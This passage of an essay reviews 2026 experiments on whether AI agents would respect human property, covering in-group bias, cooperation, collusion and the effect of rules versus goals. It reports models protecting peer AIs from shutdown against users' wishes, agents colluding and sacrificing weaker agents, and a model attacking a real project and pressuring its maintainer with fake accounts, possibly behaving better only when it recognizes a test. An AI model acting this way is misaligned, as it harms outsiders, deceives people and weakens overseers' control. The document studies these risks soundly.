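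War Communism is the best example of property seizures spreading. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and eliminated private trade. Assadi connects this to the economic collapse that followed, and notes that Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years. Russia was also suffering from the First World War and a civil war, so it is hard to estimate how much of the damage the policy caused. More importantly, the Bolsheviks opposed private property in general rather than agreeing to take it only from a separate group, so we can't infer from this case whether AIs could confine a seizure to humans. The Bolsheviks also stayed in power, which suggests that a ruling group can survive wrecking an economy.

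To show how persecution can spread, Assadi uses the example of Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for the poem about staying silent while the Nazis came for others. Niemöller supported Hitler at first, but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including some in his own congregation. The persecution reached people he considered his own because the Nazis defined their victims by ancestry, while he had been thinking of religion. Humans and AIs would be easier to tell apart. The line would be less clear if Hanson's ems existed, or if humans and AIs jointly owned the organizations that held most property.

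From these cases Assadi guesses that AIs would be most likely to take human property if a separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly met human society. He thinks it less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organizations that include both humans and AIs. That seems a fair reading of his examples, but gradual mixing would protect human property only if the ties lasted. Humans might be essential partners at first and later become owners whom the AIs could easily remove.

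### Whether today's models favor other AIs

AIs could more easily organize a seizure of only human property if they already saw each other as allies. Researchers have started to test whether language models favor AIs over people, though they mostly study small choices in which the model gives up nothing.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked models to choose between items described by a person and items described by an AI. They used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each item, a model saw the human description and an AI's description and recommended one. The choosers were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three models with downloadable weights. Because models often prefer whichever option comes first, the researchers showed each pair in both orders. They also asked people to choose without knowing who had written what. When GPT-4 had written the AI descriptions,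 the results were:

| Item | Models chose the AI's description | People chose the AI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The difference was smaller for descriptions by GPT-3.5, and it disappeared for films (56% for models and 57% for people). Only 13 people took part, about six for each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. The models are also several generations old.

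Nobody told the models which descriptions came from an AI, so they may have preferred a way of writing, and a person who had an AI write their advertisement would benefit just as much. Laurito and colleagues worry that people would have to pay for good AI models to avoid a disadvantage. This preference could make humans lose a lot of sales, but liking AI prose is very different from being willing to join other AIs in taking people's houses.

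The preference may not extend to AIs in general. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined whether models favor text that resembles their own. According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, hiring models may prefer résumés they wrote themselves to those written by humans or competing AIs. If so, they treat rival models much as they treat people, which would make it harder for AIs to unite.

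Experiments that do tell models who is human give quite different results. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI models judged how well passages matched a literary style. The models strongly favored writing they believed to be human, choosing AI passages 64.1% of the time when the researchers falsely labeled them as human work. People showed the same preference, choosing the AI passages 61.5% of the time under the false labels and 47.8% under the true ones.

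Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 AI agents into two groups and had each agent choose among 13 ways of splitting points between two others, where a better result for one meant a worse result for the other. The agents favored members of their own group, but the favoritism vanished when the researchers said that the other group consisted entirely of humans. Wang and colleagues think the models had learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which takes effect only when they recognize that they are dealing with humans.

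Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, studied trust instead of generosity. They gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabeled and 17.4% when they were labeled as AIs. When they were labeled as humans, the rate was 11.8%, which was not significantly different from the unlabeled rate. So the models trusted AIs slightly more but didn't clearly discount humans. Most of the group effects faded when the models reasoned step by step. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may explain why the models didn't distrust humans as they did other outsiders.

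These findings are mildly reassuring, but they suggest that training protects humans more than any concern for property does, and developers could change that training. In 2026, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reported that leading models would sometimes act against their users' wishes to protect another AI from shutdown.

### Why models cooperate with each other

An AI might help another because it cares about it, because the two share goals, or because it expects something in return. These motives can produce the same behavior until the two AIs' interests diverge. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to tell them apart using a simulated economy. Each model earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits a round to keep running, and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The researchers varied how they described the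 other model, how many credits each would get, and whether future partners would learn what the model had chosen.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for another model as highly as its own if the researchers called that model its "continuation" or "fork", or said that it had similar goals. It valued credits for other partners less. It also became more generous when future partners would see its choices, as one would expect from an AI that cared about its reputation. GLM-5.3 behaved broadly the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost every partner's credits as highly as its own, and showing its choices to future partners changed little. The main exception was a partner that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let the environment shut that partner down.

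AIs that cooperate for the sake of their reputation fit Assadi's argument fairly well. They would respect human property if other AIs treated theft from humans as a warning about the thief, but not if other AIs didn't care. AIs with broader concern for others might respect it either way. But every partner in this experiment was an AI, so the results don't show whether Fable's generosity would extend to people. The results also depended heavily on wording. Sol was often willing to be shut down so that its "continuation" could have 10,000 more credits, but almost never for its "fork", although the two terms meant the same thing. Perrault and Wilder warn that the findings may not apply in other settings.

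*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) suggests how AIs might come to take sides. Chen put eight agents into two groups with meaningless names and had them share points for ten rounds. The agents then made one-time decisions in which they could keep points for themselves. A group name alone led them to give their own group only about 2 points more out of 10. Watching their group favor its own members had a larger effect, adding about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents extended this favoritism to strangers with the same group name.

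Chen then wrote false histories for the agents. When an agent read that its group had treated everyone equally, its favoritism almost disappeared. When it read that its group had favored outsiders, it favored outsiders too. This happened with all 15 models. Some of the newest models behaved more evenly in the ordinary version. GPT-6 Astra split its points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism. But Astra still responded strongly to a false history in which groups favored their own members.

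If more capable AIs also learn which side to take by watching others, early precedents could matter a great deal. Other AIs might learn from a few unpunished thefts that they can steal from humans, or learn from a record of AIs honoring human claims that they should not. Property would then be more like the focal point that Assadi describes, but that focal point could also be changed. Chen's experiments did not involve dividing real wealth, and an AI with a great deal to gain might pay less attention to custom.

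People already treat humans and AIs differently. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain over 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labeled some players as AIs, although all of them were human. In mixed groups, players labeled as AIs earned about 18% less. They joined slightly fewer deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. Describing the supposed AIs as representatives of humans made no clear difference. These results give some reason to doubt Assadi's hope that humans and AIs will not become opposing camps.

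## Do rules or goals explain more in experiments with today's AI agents?

Hanson expects selfish AIs to behave well under good rules. If he is right, giving the same AIs different rules should change the results a great deal. Yudkowsky expects an AI's goals to decide the outcome under almost any rules, so swapping the AIs should matter more. In 2026 several groups tried these changes on a small scale, putting language models into games and markets and varying the rules, the models or both.

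Swapping one model for another can change abilities as well as goals. Two models with identical instructions may behave differently because training gave them different inclinations, or because one is better at planning ahead. Most of these experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

### One game with five rules

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, gave three AI agents 12 units of resources between them and had each decide how much to contribute to a common fund. The fund had to reach a target within three rounds, or no agent survived. If it was still short after the first or second round, one of five rules determined who dropped out: nobody, a random agent, an agent the group voted out, the poorest agent or the richest. Chen instructed the agents to survive and become the richest.

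Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, 19 ways of dividing the resources and 12 targets. For each model, switching from its safest rule to its most dangerous one raised the average share of agents lost by 22 to 58 percentage points. But the differences between models under the same rule were at least as large, at 31 to 68 points.

| Who drops out when the fund is short | Model with the fewest losses | Model with the most losses | Difference |
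|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end | Five models, 0% | Gemini 3 Pro, 41% | 41 points |
| A random agent | GPT-4.1 nano, 9% | GPT-5.1, 40% | 31 points |
| An agent the group votes out | GPT-4.1 nano, 8% | GPT-5.1, 76% | 68 points |
| The poorest agent | GPT-4.1 nano, 15% | GPT-5.1, 71% | 56 points |
| The richest agent | Gemini 3 Pro, 9% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 58% | 49 points |

The safest rule depended on the model. Removing the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. The only warning that held for all seven models was against removing the poorest agent. That rule was not clearly the safest for any combination of resources and target, and a poorest agent dropped out in 30% to 87% of the games played under it.

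Suppose the three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund's target is 10. All three could survive by contributing 10 of their 12 units at the start. But an agent that contributes risks becoming the poorest, and the poorest agent drops out. The two richer agents hold 11 units between them, so they can contribute nothing in the first round, let the poorest agent drop out and fill the fund later. Several of the models did this.

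Chen then tested GPT-5.1 in a one-round version of the game. When the instructions named the poorest agent as the one who would lose, a poorest agent dropped out in 81% of games. When Chen deleted that sentence but kept the rule itself, the figure fell to 22%, and first-round payments rose from 29% of the target to 129%. Changing the stated goal had a comparatively modest effect. In the three-round game, replacing the instruction to become the richest with a cooperative goal lowered the share of games in which a poorest agent dropped out from 87% to 68%.

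Chen concludes that naming a victim makes agents target it. But the deleted sentence also let the two better-off agents infer that they were safe. Without it, each agent had reason to worry about itself. That worry is close to the fear that Assadi hopes will protect human property, and it seems to have protected the poorest agent at first. Over three rounds, however, the agents worked out the hidden rule by watching who dropped out, and the poorest agent's losses climbed back to 65%.

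### One market with five sets of trading rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) set up a market with four buyers and four sellers, each of whom could trade one unit per period. The buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The group could gain at most 120 per period, from three trades (70 + 45 + 5). Chupilkin tested four models under five sets of trading rules, running ten markets of five periods for each combination of model and rules.

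In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed offer and the highest bids are matched with the lowest asking prices, the agents realized 88.6% of the possible gains. The same agents realized only 56.4% in bilateral bargaining, where each buyer meets a random seller and each side makes one proposal.

Random pairing itself accounts for about half of that 32-point difference, regardless of how the agents behaved. It creates many pairs that can't trade profitably, such as a buyer who values a unit at 50 and a seller whose cost is 85. Even perfect bargainers would therefore gain an average of only 101.25 out of 120, or 84%. Worse bargaining accounts for the rest of the difference.

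The rules had an even larger effect on who received the gains. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices and buyers chose among them, but 14% when buyers posted the prices. Total gains were almost the same in both cases, at about 66% of the maximum. This matters for what humans would keep, because a change in the rules could move most of the income from one group to another without shrinking the economy.

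As in the survival game, models differed widely under the same rule. In a continuous double auction, where agents arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer or post their own, GPT-5 realized 89% of the possible gains and Gemini 2.5 Flash realized 35%. Yet Gemini was the best of the four models at bilateral bargaining, with 81%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 realized 33%. Testing the models in just one of these markets would therefore give a misleading idea of which trades better. The experiment used only one set of values and costs. It also didn't let agents take goods without paying, so it measured trading skill more than willingness to respect property.

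### Written bans and enforced penalties

Agents in these two experiments could not break the rules, but people can break laws, so it matters whether an agent will obey a rule against something profitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied two simulated companies, each run by an AI agent and able to make the same two products. If each company mostly makes a different product, they avoid competing and can earn more at their customers' expense.

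The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. Collusion became severe in 50% of runs with no rule against it. Adding a written ban to the agents' instructions lowered this only to 44.4%, and for GPT-5 Mini collusion was on average worse with the ban than without it. In the third condition, a program monitored the market and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

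Enforcement helped all six combinations of models, including pairs from different developers. But the agents didn't simply accept the rule. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and imposed at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a simple condition for deterrence. If p is the chance of a penalty, S is its cost and G is the gain from colluding, a selfish company will obey when

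pS ≥ G.

If colluding earns a company an extra $1,000 and the chance of a penalty is one half, the penalty must cost at least $2,000 to deter it. Hanson relies on this kind of reasoning because it doesn't require the company to respect the law or care about its customers.

The experiment's main weakness is that the program penalized the same production patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents might have learned to avoid those patterns while limiting competition in another way. Total profits did fall by about 16% compared with runs that had no rule, but fines could explain some of that.

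In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) found that a written rule could work very well even without enforcement. An agent had to decide whether to send a restricted file to an outside specialist without permission. It broke the restriction in 46 of 384 trials when there was no rule, but never did when there was a detailed written one.

One likely reason for the difference is that this rule was easier to follow. It covered a single, easily recognized act, while collusion is a pattern of production over many rounds. The agent also gave up little by obeying, since it could ask for approval and earn 9 points instead of 10. This is somewhat encouraging for developers of law-following AI, but property law has to hold even when an agent could gain a great deal by breaking it.

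### Contracts and mediators among selfish agents

Hanson's argument also depends on selfish AIs cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximize their own points in four standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers compared several arrangements that in theory let selfish players cooperate. On their scale, 0 is what players earn if everyone betrays the others and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

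| Arrangement | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with records of past conduct | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| The same partners for many rounds | 0.59 |
| A mediator that acts for players who choose to use it | 0.70 |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. Average earnings fell to 0.02 with no arrangement, but rose to at least 0.99 with repeated play, mediation or contracts. This is good evidence for Hanson, because competition between selfish agents led to more cooperation once suitable institutions existed.

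The choice of model still mattered. Under contracts, GPT-4o earned 0.45, while a version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.14. The Gemini score is more than its share from full cooperation, which is possible because contracts can also transfer money between players.

A theorem in the same paper explains why these arrangements can work. Each arrangement can make an outcome stable if every player prefers it to the selfish one, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and records of past conduct are detailed enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will reach that outcome, since the selfish one remains stable too. It also doesn't show that people outside the game would benefit. Tewolde and colleagues warn that better cooperation between agents could amount to collusion against everyone else, which is the danger Yudkowsky sees in AIs that coordinate well.

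Rules can also limit the damage from agents with hostile goals. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market in which 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could take a partner's goods and give nothing in return. Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules while adding agents that tried to disrupt the market, and found that a neutral mediator that could carry out trades for both sides worked best. They then repeatedly improved the attackers' instructions, but the best attack reduced honest agents' gains by only 13.3% and the market never collapsed. The attackers could cheat their trading partners but could not corrupt the mediator, which was part of the simulation's software.

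### What contracts cannot cover

Contracts did well in these games partly because they could cover everything that mattered. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that, under certain conditions, rules alone fall short when they can't cover everything that matters.

Suppose two companies' AI agents each write half of a program. Careful work by either agent costs its own company $6 and is worth $5 to each company. If both agents are careful, each company gains $4 (5 + 5 − 6). But a selfish agent does better by being careless, because its company saves $6 and loses only $5. Suppose the companies sign a contract, but a court can check only whether the code arrived, not how carefully it was written. Any payment for delivering code would go to careful and careless agents alike, so it wouldn't change what they do. Two selfish agents would both be careless,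 and neither company would gain anything.

Now suppose each agent cares about its own company's gain plus λ times the combined gain of both companies. Being careful costs its own company a net $1 but adds $4 to the combined gain, so the agent will be careful if λ is greater than 1/4. A fairly mild concern for the other company is therefore enough to make the agent careful, which the contract could not do.

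The theorem covers any situation in which the people enforcing a rule can't distinguish between circumstances that call for different actions. They have to apply the same rule to all of them. For a given rule M, let W* be the highest possible total welfare. Let W(M) be the highest total that selfish agents can reach when none of them would gain by changing its own action alone. Averaged over all circumstances, Huang and colleagues show that

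E[W* − W(M)] > 0

for every rule of the kind they consider. Fines, bonuses and restrictions can reduce the loss but never remove it.

The proof relies mainly on the assumption that, under every available rule, there are some circumstances in which selfish agents would abandon every best course of action. In those circumstances they fall short of W*, and in all others they can at most equal it, so they fall short on average. The important question is when the assumption holds.

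Huang and colleagues give two conditions under which it does, at least where an agent always gains by betraying others. The first is that nobody can prove the agent betrayed the others, as with the careless programmers. The second is that the largest available penalty is smaller than the gain from betrayal. The second would fit humans' dealings with very powerful AIs, since humans might have no penalty large enough to outweigh the value of what the AIs could take.

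The assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant. In the example, if a court could measure the $5 benefit of careful work, the companies could solve the problem by paying for that work. Huang and colleagues also discuss an objection by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. If people can predict what each outcome would be worth to them and can commit never to renegotiate, they may be able to write contracts about those values without describing every circumstance. Other economists doubt that real people could meet these conditions.

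The theorem also gives only a minimum for the average loss, which is the probability of the rarest circumstance multiplied by the smallest amount by which agents can fall short. If these were 1% and $200, the average loss would be at least $2, and many people would accept a loss that small to be able to rely on selfish agents.

However, the loss was large in the experiments. Huang and colleagues had five models play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player also chose a level of effort that no contract could depend on. They told some agents to maximize their own payoff and others to maximize the group's total, and gave a third set neither instruction. The table shows how often the two players reached the best joint outcome.

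| Contract | Told to serve themselves | Neither instruction | Told to serve the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Written but not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Enforced by a program | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Agents that served the group hardly needed contracts, while selfish agents did poorly even when contracts were enforced. Goals mattered most where the rules left something out. When the researchers removed the hidden effort, so that contracts could cover everything, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 points to 16.

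The middle column is harder to explain. Without a contract, four of the five models seemed to have almost no concern for the other player. Yet an agreement that nobody enforced made most agents cooperate, and enforcement added nothing. The models may have learned from human writing that one should keep promises. They seem to have some of the sense of honor that Yudkowsky expected selfish AIs to lack, though an instruction to be selfish removed most of the effect.

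The same researchers also ran a fishing game in which agents shared a pond. Selfish agents tried to exceed the agreed catch in 28% of rounds when a program enforced the limit, compared with 39% without enforcement. Enforcement also made bad contracts harder to escape. Agents often set limits far below what the pond could sustain, and when an inefficient contract was in force, they renegotiated it in only about 12% of rounds. Where the pond refilled at a steady rate, groups with enforced contracts caught fewer fish in total than groups with no contract.

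Concern for others solved these problems because Huang and colleagues defined the group to include everyone whose welfare counted. An AI that favored other AIs might work just as hard for a group that excluded humans. An agent that puts the group first is also easy to exploit, and a single selfish agent in the fishing game could ruin the pond for everyone.

### How much rules and models explain

Four of these experiments report results for every combination of rules and models, or of rules and instructed goals, so the effects can be roughly compared. The variation in each set of results, measured by squared distance from the overall average, splits into three parts: differences between the averages for each rule, differences between the averages for each model or goal, and a remainder due to particular combinations of the two.

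| Experiment | Rules | Models or goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival game, agents lost | 27% | 38% | 34% |
| Market, gains from trade | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Two companies, level of collusion | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Hidden effort, best outcome reached | 16% | 68% | 16% |

These percentages mostly reflect what the researchers chose to compare. The collusion experiment compared heavy fines with no fines, using fairly similar commercial models, so the rules explain most of the variation. The hidden-effort experiment compared agents with opposite instructions, so their goals explain most of it. Testing more extreme rules or goals could change the percentages. The comparison also leaves out chance differences between repeated runs, which may account for some of the apparent effect of a particular combination of rules and goals.

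The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky depends on how widely future AIs will differ from each other and from humans. Yudkowsky had in mind goals far stranger than those of today's language models. If he is right about future AIs, these experiments probably understate the importance of goals. But the experiments give some reason to put more work into rules if future AIs are no more varied than today's.

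Combinations of rule and model explained a large share of the results in the first two experiments, which is a practical problem for both sides. Chen found that the safest rule for one model could be the most dangerous for another. A law that a government tested on this year's AIs might therefore work badly with next year's, even if the new AIs' goals were no worse. Greater ability alone may cause trouble. GPT-4.1 nano, one of the weakest models in Chen's survival game, lost the fewest agents under three of the five rules, while the much more capable GPT-5.1 lost the most under the same three.

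### Teams and shared resources

The results so far come from games with points, but in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) gave agents software and consulting tasks. They found that teams could act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from agents leaving responsibility to each other. In teams, agents did less checking and were more likely to ignore problems or pass them on. Group chats and criticism from other agents didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

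These remedies change how the team is organized without changing the models, so they support the view that institutions matter. But the failure they fix is carelessness, and naming a safety lead would be much less useful if the lead, like the other agents, wanted to get around the rules.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) found that groups in four simulated settings with shared resources did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. This fits the earlier example of rival booking systems that leave restaurant tables empty. Separate agents each pursue one user's interests and may use up what they share, while a single agent can weigh the interests of every user. The finding lends some support to Yudkowsky's early hope for one friendly AI with no rivals, but all the users would then depend on that AI's goals.

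### An attack on a real project

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

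In later variations of the scenario, the institute told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked about the attack separately, the model often described it as harmful, so it could identify the harm and still attack while working on a task.

The institute's test is less reassuring than the experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which agents stopped favoring their own group when the other group was human. Those agents were only dividing points between others and had nothing to lose, while in the institute's test an attack could help the model finish its job. Concern for humans may influence an AI's choices when nothing else is at stake but have little effect when it conflicts with the AI's task.

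During the test, the model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the results don't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement could come from better goals or from better recognition of tests.

### What the agents could not do

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a true society of AI agents would need members with their own objectives, shared rules, freedom to make decisions, and a large population that keeps interacting. They conclude that no existing system has all four. The games and markets in this section had between two and 18 agents, most running models well behind the best available by late 2026.

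The agents also had to accept the rules. In the collusion experiment, a company could not refuse to pay a fine, move to another country or take over the program that monitored it. Suppose colluding is worth $800 but carries a 50% chance of a $2,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $1,000, so a selfish company obeys. If it could avoid paying 30% of its penalties, the expected penalty would fall to $700 and it would collude. An AI powerful enough to worry Yudkowsky might avoid nearly every penalty, and none of these experiments gave agents that power.

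The games also did not include people with savings that AIs might want to take. In one game that Tewolde and colleagues used, players could not exclude anyone from sharing a pot, because the researchers had already decided who would share it. Each of the three players has one unit to put into the pot, which grows by half and is split equally, so each receives 1.5 if everyone contributes. If one player were a human with nothing to contribute, the two AIs' contributions would grow to 3 and each of the three players would receive 1. If the AIs could exclude the human, they would receive 1.5 each.
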